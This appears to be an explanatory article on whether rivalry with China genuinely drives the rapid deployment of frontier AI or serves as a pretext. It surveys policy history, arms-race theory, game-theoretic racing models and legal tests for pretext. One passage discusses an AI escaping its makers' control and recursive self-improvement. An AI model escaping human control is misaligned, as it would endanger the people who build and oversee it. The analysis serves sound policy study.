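# The AI race with China as a reason for rapid deployment: genuine driver or pretext?

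## What is the AI race argument, and who makes it?

The AI race argument is the claim that a country must develop and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) fast, with few restraints, because a rival country will otherwise get ahead. The two countries are nearly always the United States and China. Deployment here means putting an AI system into use, whether by releasing it to the public, running it on a company's own internal work, or supplying it to a government. American officials from both main parties and the heads of many companies that build AI make the argument. Critics reply that companies and politicians talk up the race because it brings them money, light regulation and power.

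Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several companies that build these models aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. Some strategists expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, have been the US government's main tool for slowing China down.

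### Three claims that travel together

People who invoke the race usually claim that countries are racing, that the race pushes companies to deploy fast, and that it justifies light rules. These claims need different evidence. Government plans and budgets can show whether Washington and Beijing are competing for an advantage from AI (a state race). Whether that competition makes a company deploy faster depends on what the company would have done without it, because companies also compete with one another for customers, investors, staff and technical lead. This commercial race would go on even if China had no AI industry. Someone could accept the first two claims and still think light rules are a bad idea.

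Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said that military AI is going to be a race, "and therefore speed wins". He has also said that moving too slowly is more dangerous for the country than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between an AI system's aims and those of people. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both remarks in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as examples of a race framing that rewards speed over caution.

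The last two American administrations both believed the US was in an AI race with China, but they drew opposite conclusions from it about rules for AI companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the plan had been to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict. The Biden administration also ordered AI companies to report basic safety information. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the decision by pointing to the strength of a new Chinese model.

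### How far "arms race" fits

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than headline writers do. In 1979 Michael Wallace defined it as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors. The nations must be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in defence budgets at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 to 25. The usual examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

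The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He found that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on strength and interdependence, but that AI does not meet the one on spending. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre later told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the figure was roughly 1 percent, and said that militaries were competing over which could best adopt the technology.

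*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article on the history of the race story, reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. (This is evidently a narrower count than the $5 billion.) That is growth of about 30 percent a year, well into the range Wallace considered dangerous. But Wallace measured total military spending, and AI is only about one percent of the budget, so its growth barely changes the total.

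The phrase comes closest to fitting military systems, but even there Scharre prefers "security dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis's term for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, and all of them may end up with less control over a war. Scharre also worries that belief in a race will lead armed forces to field systems before they have tested them properly. In Scharre's example, though, the pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. Managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

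General-purpose models fit the idea of an arms race less well. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. It has uses in every industry, most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons, and nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count missiles. Commercial competition fits worst. Companies chase revenue and market share, and a country's standing depends on which measure one picks. *AI and Arms Races*, an article from the Washington policy institute CEPA, warns that an "artful selection" of statistics can support any story about who is ahead.

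Competitors can also close a lead quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods largely secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in the same way. Arbel and Tokson conclude that releasing o1 did much to erode OpenAI's lead, because it showed competitors that the approach worked. They concede that leads in the most advanced chip-printing machines and in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire.

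### From 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters admitted that China lagged in high-end chips and basic theory. They also gave considerable space to ageing, health care and economic growth, which American accounts of the plan tend to pass over. It remains disputed whether Beijing wants the same thing from AI as Silicon Valley.

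The response in the United States was quick. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security summit that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI". His remark is the first entry in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline compiled by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restrictions on American companies would make them fall behind Chinese ones. The timeline has dozens of such entries, many from people who were then opposing privacy or antitrust laws. It is good evidence of when speakers invoked China, but it does little to show whether they meant what they said.

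Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials that Congress had set up in 2018. Its *Final Report* came out in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They called China an AI peer in many areas and asked for $40 billion in federal research money as a "modest down payment". The commissioners were more careful with the race metaphor than their successors would be, writing in the report's executive summary that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon".

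The race became American policy in 2022. American officials had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) abandoned that approach to advanced chips, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists military planning, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as the reasons. Here the race led to more regulation of American business.

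OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and talk in Washington turned to AGI. According to Transformer, the idea caught on among officials that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The same year a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

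The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In July, three of Trump's senior officials wrote in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" and had to win it "just like we won the space race", a comparison the commission had rejected four years earlier. The plan tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. But it also calls for research into how AI models work, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and tighter enforcement of chip export controls.

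The argument met more opposition in 2026. In the spring Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead. By the end of the year the heads of several leading American AI companies, some of whom had made the race argument for years, had called for a slower pace.

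### Two meanings of winning

A writer for The Intercept (2019) complained that victory in this race "remains completely undefined", but officials have since defined it at least twice.

In the later Biden years, winning the AI race meant reaching AGI first. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, sums up the belief in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as "whoever crosses the finish line first wins a permanent strategic advantage".

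The belief rests on the premise that it is possible to build an AI that would give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this premise separately. The best argument for the premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors and a small lead compounds. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to deny China chips, since access to chips limits how fast a country can build such an AI.

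Several of Trump's advisers did not accept it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips, models and software that AI applications depend on. Trump signed an order to promote exports of that stack on the day the plan came out, and the government lists the order on its *AI Action Plan* page. On this view, selling chips to China can count as winning. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. The chipmaker Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

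The change in what the race meant was never complete, since the plan included tighter export controls. But it strongly affects the case for rapid deployment. A laboratory can pull ahead in a race to AGI without releasing anything, and a public release may even help its rivals, as o1 seems to have helped DeepSeek. Winning a race for worldwide adoption, however, requires releasing and exporting products quickly.

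### Who says what now

President Trump said at the July 2025 launch of his AI Action Plan that America started the AI race and "is going to win it", as quoted in NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Concern about China is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

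Company leaders agree that China is the rival in AI but disagree about how to respond. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He wants stricter chip controls, which Nvidia calls "misguided".

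Among the critics, the AI Now Institute argues that the race "insulates" American AI firms "from regulatory friction" because it makes any call for accountability look like an attack on the national interest. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, says, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it come true.

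Few of these critics think everyone on the other side is pretending. Graylin says that Washington's strategy reflects "genuine strategic concerns" and that the competition is real. The Transformer article, written by Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author on the research behind it, acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" while others want contracts and looser rules. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder supported two of the think tanks behind the Biden-era chip strategy. Arbel and Tokson leave motive open, writing that a race can upset the balance between speed and safety "either by creating real pressure or by providing a convenient alibi" to laboratories that had already put safety second.

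## How could rivalry between countries make a company release AI sooner?

Rivalry with China can make an American company launch a model sooner only by influencing the company's leaders, officials in Washington, investors or staff, who all have some influence over the date. There is a reasonable case that it affects all of them. But much of the pressure is to speed up research, which is different from releasing a model to the public sooner.

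### How the pressure reaches a company

The most direct way rivalry could speed up a release is through the beliefs of a company's leaders. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would probably become the main source of any nation's military and economic strength. He pictured a country with 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on weapons research and so on. Against a country three years behind, he wrote, it could be like an army of Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry other than profit.

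Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this outlook the dominance doctrine. It holds that AI will recursively improve itself, and that the leader will use its AI to develop weapons and defences that can easily neutralise every opponent. Coming second would therefore mean losing almost everything. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its AI, and the argument for racing is much weaker without that assumption.

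A leader who holds this belief should want faster research above all, because the step that matters, AI improving AI, happens inside the company. Selling a model funds more research, but it can also help competitors, as the release of o1 seems to have helped DeepSeek. A leader acting on the dominance doctrine alone might well therefore release less.

Wanting its country to stay ahead gives a company a reason to hurry only if the company's own speed affects the country's position. Suppose three American companies are within a few months of one another and the best Chinese laboratory is further back. If one of the three spent an extra two months on testing, the United States would still lead. A chief executive who refuses to wait in that situation is probably worried about the other two companies, or thinks the country is safer if their own company wins.

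Government pressure can make a company move faster regardless of what anyone there believes. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Pete Hegseth's remark that "speed wins" came with an order to build AI into various military systems. Companies that want contracts for this work have to supply working systems on the Pentagon's timetable. This speeds up deployment in government, but speeds up public release only indirectly.

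Government favour probably matters more for public release. Mandatory testing before launch delays release, and officials who fear falling behind China are less likely to require it. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump responded that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He also said that the United States could not risk losing its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). A company that wants to wait therefore knows that Washington will not make its competitors wait too. This is the clearest case of rivalry between countries speeding up both research and release, and it would affect even an executive who never thought about China.

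Investors also push companies to release sooner, though their connection to the race between countries is looser. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues cite the line as an example of the dominance doctrine. It too assumes that a lead compounds, but the lead is one company's over other companies. An investor who accepts this will want to back whoever is in front, and the easiest way for a company to prove that it is in front is to release something outsiders can test. Investment therefore speeds up public release as well as research. This pressure comes from commercial competition. Rivalry with China may add to investors' confidence if they expect Washington to protect American companies, but that is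 a guess about their motives.

There is less evidence about how this rivalry affects staff. People who think they are serving their country may accept longer hours and shorter tests. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. He could have meant a race against OpenAI as easily as one against China.

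Staff can also object to haste. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. When patriotism does motivate staff, it mostly speeds up research, since researchers rarely set launch dates.

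### The careful company's reasoning

A company may put pressure on itself to release AI sooner because it thinks it is more responsible than its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete with it on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

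The reasoning speeds up both research and release, because a company has to be near the front for others to copy it, and it has to sell products to pay for staying there. The reasoning may be sincere, but that is hard for an outsider to judge because the company's conscience and its commercial interest both favor staying in front. Amodei's description of the danger in that essay, "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", doesn't mention China.

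Rivalry first weakens companies' promises to stop, because a careful company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay developing or releasing a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats the change as part of a general loosening "in the race to be first". The article also cites a warning about "race conditions" from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and explains the phrase as pressure to outpace "rivals or rival nations". Commercial and national rivalry are very hard to separate when the people involved use one word for both.

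Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that if Chinese laboratories catch up, companies in both countries will probably "feel more pressure to release new models and products faster" and skimp on safety measures before launch. Governments could also become reluctant to regulate. This is a forecast, because the paper estimates that American models are still at least several months ahead. Anthropic wants a secure American lead of 12 to 24 months, which the government would protect with tighter controls on chips. Those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. That does not make the mechanism wrong, and there is a formal argument for something close to it.

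### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

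A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be unsure of its own capability because it knows what staff and money it has, but not how hard the problem is.

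Take μ = 1, and suppose a team trims its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning goes up by 0.01, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, its own AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the loss are equal. For any μ, that point is

*s* = μ / (*ne*)

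or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 the results look like this:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Enmity between competitors encourages them to rush and, less obviously, so does having more competitors. Each team in a crowded field is unlikely to win, so its precautions seldom affect the world. Extra speed still improves its chances as much as ever, so it has little reason to be cautious.

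All five teams in the bottom row would do better if they all chose complete safety. Each could then expect a payoff of 0.6, compared with the 0.24 implied by a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that applies the model to companies.

In the two middle rows, two teams that hate each other and four teams with half the enmity are equally careless, because the formula depends only on *n* multiplied by *e*. More companies and more hostility between countries both reduce caution, so an observer who sees companies rushing cannot tell from that alone whether geopolitics or ordinary competition is the cause.

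Amodei's swordsmen analogy amounts to claiming that *e* is close to 1 between the United States and China. Between two American companies it is probably lower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that a company may prefer a competitor's victory to a disaster, for instance because being first is not worth that much or because a disaster would damage the economy it depends on. Nobody has measured *e* in either case. The basic model uses the same *e* for every team, though Armstrong and colleagues mention varying it between teams as a possible refinement.

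They also worked out what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. This is Anthropic's point about neck-and-neck competition, that a comfortable lead leaves room for care. But what matters is the lead over the nearest competitor, wherever it is based. If a company is a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory but a month ahead of another American one, its lead is a month, and export controls do nothing to lengthen it.

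In this model, having more information can make disaster more likely. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is one in two when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and two in three when each team knows both.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who make the race argument usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Critics often say that the real game is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if sure the other will help, and otherwise goes for the rabbit. A stag hunt can still lead to a race, but it can also lead to mutual restraint, which both sides prefer.

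In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs enforcement because each side gains by cheating, whereas in a stag hunt the main problem is verifying that the other side is complying.

Abraham and colleagues show that the same rules can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a careful or a fast route to AGI, and one of them is certain to reach it. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country chooses the fast route, the careful one arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If at least one country chooses the fast route, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, when it is smaller.

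Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. The expression on the left is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so everything depends on whether the danger costs more or less than 2. These are the payoffs to one country:

| Cost of danger (*c*) | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In the top row, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does (7 beats 6, and 5 beats 3), so both go fast and get 5 when they could have had 6. In the bottom row, a country does best by staying careful if it trusts its rival, and by going fast if it doesn't. Without trust, both may end up with 3. The title of the RAND study refers to a prisoner's dilemma, but the study finds one only under some conditions.

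A 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler threshold, based on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe reaches 10 percent. The threshold is 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if the two are equal. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, so believing that China must not win does not by itself make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

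The gap between winning and losing matters in the RAND formula but not in the LessWrong post, because the two models mean different things by holding back. In the LessWrong post it means not building at all, and if neither side builds, nobody loses. In the RAND model somebody always builds AGI, and the only choice is how carefully. A company deciding whether to spend another month on testing is in a situation more like the one in the RAND model.

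Fear of losing also matters again in the LessWrong version once the countries doubt each other. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a country should build only if it thinks the rival is more than 56 percent likely to be building. If losing is worth −4, that threshold falls to 33 percent. So the more Americans dread a Chinese victory, the surer they need to be that China is holding back before they do the same, which makes restraint harder even though both sides want it.

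The main dispute is over how much governments fear a catastrophe compared with a defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. Because this formula leaves out catastrophe, a country that pauses alone can only lose. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reason for racing is also a reason to fear it. An AI that could overwhelm every other military would be a mortal danger to its own makers if it escaped their control, and the very rapid progress needed to gain such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. They conclude that mutual restraint is both safer and strategically better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

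The incentive to race also depends on the size of the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it is possible for the leader to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. This weakens the argument of officials who say both that America is comfortably ahead and that it cannot wait, although it also supports their fear that a rival would exploit a pause.

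### Companies without countries

In recent economic models, companies fall into the same trap even without governments. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become, on average, bad for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can at an expected loss.

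This could explain why some executives warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology. They may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. This conflicts with the careful company's assumption that the others will press on regardless.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without any government telling them to. In their model, each company can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing cannot last, and the companies keep the frontier roughly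 in step with safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a bigger lead before its competitor notices, so cheating becomes more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increased the danger, but the two results are compatible. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once and can never respond to the others, so it can use that knowledge only to judge how close its rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can respond, so a promise to slow down is more credible when the other side can see it being broken.

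None of these models can show that the pressure exists. Modellers choose the numbers, and small changes in them can turn one game into another. Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications, among them that both countries see the risks in the same way and that a country cannot do better by letting its rival get there first. The most important one here is that countries guide their companies' choices. The model therefore assumes the link from the state race to the company, which critics of the race argument doubt. The models of competing companies do not include countries.

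Most of the models also end when somebody builds AGI, so they are more useful for studying the speed of research than the timing of a product launch. Fudenberg and Koh come closer to modeling launches, because in their version with hidden AI models a company earns nothing from a new model until it deploys it. But they fix the delay before deployment in advance, so the companies never decide whether to release early.

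## How can a genuine driver be told from a pretext?

Nobody can observe what a company would have done if China had no AI industry. People therefore rely on indirect signs to judge whether rivalry with China sped up a launch, and they often confuse causes, justifications and pretexts.

A cause, or genuine driver, is a pressure without which the company would have acted differently. If a company released a model in April but would have waited until June had it faced no Chinese competitors, rivalry with China drove the April release. A justification is a fact that makes the early release a good idea, whether or not anyone at the company considered it. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. If rivalry with China was a pretext, the company would have released the model in April without it.

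Whether a company's rush helps its country does not show why the company is rushing, since it could rush only for money and still help, or rush out of sincere fear of China and be wrong about China. Evidence that executives sincerely fear China also does not by itself show that the fear speeds up deployment. A chief executive might fear China but would have launched in April anyway because another American company was about to launch. In that case China is neither a driver nor a pretext, because the fear did not change the date and the chief executive was not lying about it.

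### A contrived reason

Judges sometimes have to decide whether an official's stated reason was the real one, and the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) gives an idea of how much evidence that takes. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

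Five of the nine justices did not accept this. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the department's papers from that time linked it to voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director sought a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers supplied much of the material for its letter of request. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived".

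A different majority in the same ruling held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence he had. So there was a respectable argument for the citizenship question, but Ross lost because he had apparently not acted on it. Schwartz and Hayes (2019), in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*, explain that the department could still return with its real reason. It ran out of time, and the census went ahead without the question.

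The Supreme Court also said that judges may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official had other, unstated ones. Officials often have political motives too, and these alone do not make their public reasons false. But Ross gave only the voting rights reason, and it seemed to have played no part in his decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had additional reasons. He warned that political opponents can easily stir up controversy with accusations of pretext.

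The justices had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and still disagreed. Outsiders rarely have comparable records about an AI model's launch. AI companies also tend to give several reasons at once, which makes it much harder to show that one of them had no influence on the decision.

### Belief and profit together

Some people who make the race argument would profit if they were right. Leopold Aschenbrenner followed his 2024 essay on the race to AGI by starting a hedge fund named after it. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund doesn't show whether he was sincere, because he could have started it either because he believed the essay or because he had written the essay to advertise it.

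Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI, later founded White Stork, a company that develops AI attack drones for Ukraine. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article hostile to Schmidt's circle, concedes that the desire for profit and the desire to keep America ahead of China are "often intertwined".

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, gave the best-known account of how such motives combine in politics. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had expected as a government economist that industries would oppose costly regulations, and was surprised to find that some were afraid of losing them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, while bootleggers,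 who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down competitors for a day.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argues that lasting regulation needs both moral appeals and campaign money. He adds that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but would never support a ban on drinking it.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern fits the race argument fairly well. The Baptists are people who fear a world dominated by China, and the bootleggers are companies that want contracts, subsidies or lighter rules. One person can be both. The fit is looser than in Yandle's examples because the companies often want fewer rules rather than more, though chip export controls are the kind of regulation he had in mind.

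Yandle's theory explains how a policy finds enough support to pass, but not whether the Baptists are right. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another economist with experience of several administrations, finds the alliance everywhere but finds that the winning "Baptist" argument varies greatly with who is in power. On AI, the Biden and Trump administrations based opposite policies on the same argument.

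People can also use a real problem to win a favour they wanted for other reasons. Yandle's example is the American subsidy for corn ethanol, which members of Congress from oil-producing areas were trying to end in the late 1990s. Corn growers already wanted the subsidy, but when governments agreed the Kyoto protocol on climate change in 1997, they began to present ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived. The race with China could likewise be real while a company uses it to get something it would have asked for anyway.

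AI companies usually profit from the race argument, as critics often point out, but they would profit whether or not they believed it. A drug company also profits from a vaccine, and that doesn't prove the disease is imaginary. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". That explains why they bring it up so often, but their employers may or may not believe the argument.

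Profiting from rapid deployment makes a company's warnings about China less reliable. If it would give the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is weak evidence of the danger, and listeners have to check some other way.

### Arms build-ups in the Cold War

Scholars of the Cold War faced the same question about weapons. *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), by Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, sets out the main explanations for why states build them. In the action–reaction model, a state builds weapons because its rival does. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from inside the country, where armed services want budgets, manufacturers want orders and politicians want votes. The book also discusses a technological imperative, in which states keep replacing their weapons because the technology keeps advancing.

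These explanations can all be true of the same build-up. A long rivalry leaves a country with laboratories, factories and military offices set up to stay ahead, and their staff carry on even when the rival does nothing new. The rivalry explains why these organizations exist, but it no longer determines what they ask for each year.

The "missile gap" shows how hard it is to tell a genuine driver from a pretext, even with the archives open. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts knew very little about Soviet factories. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, late that year the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960,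 while the Air Force forecast 500.

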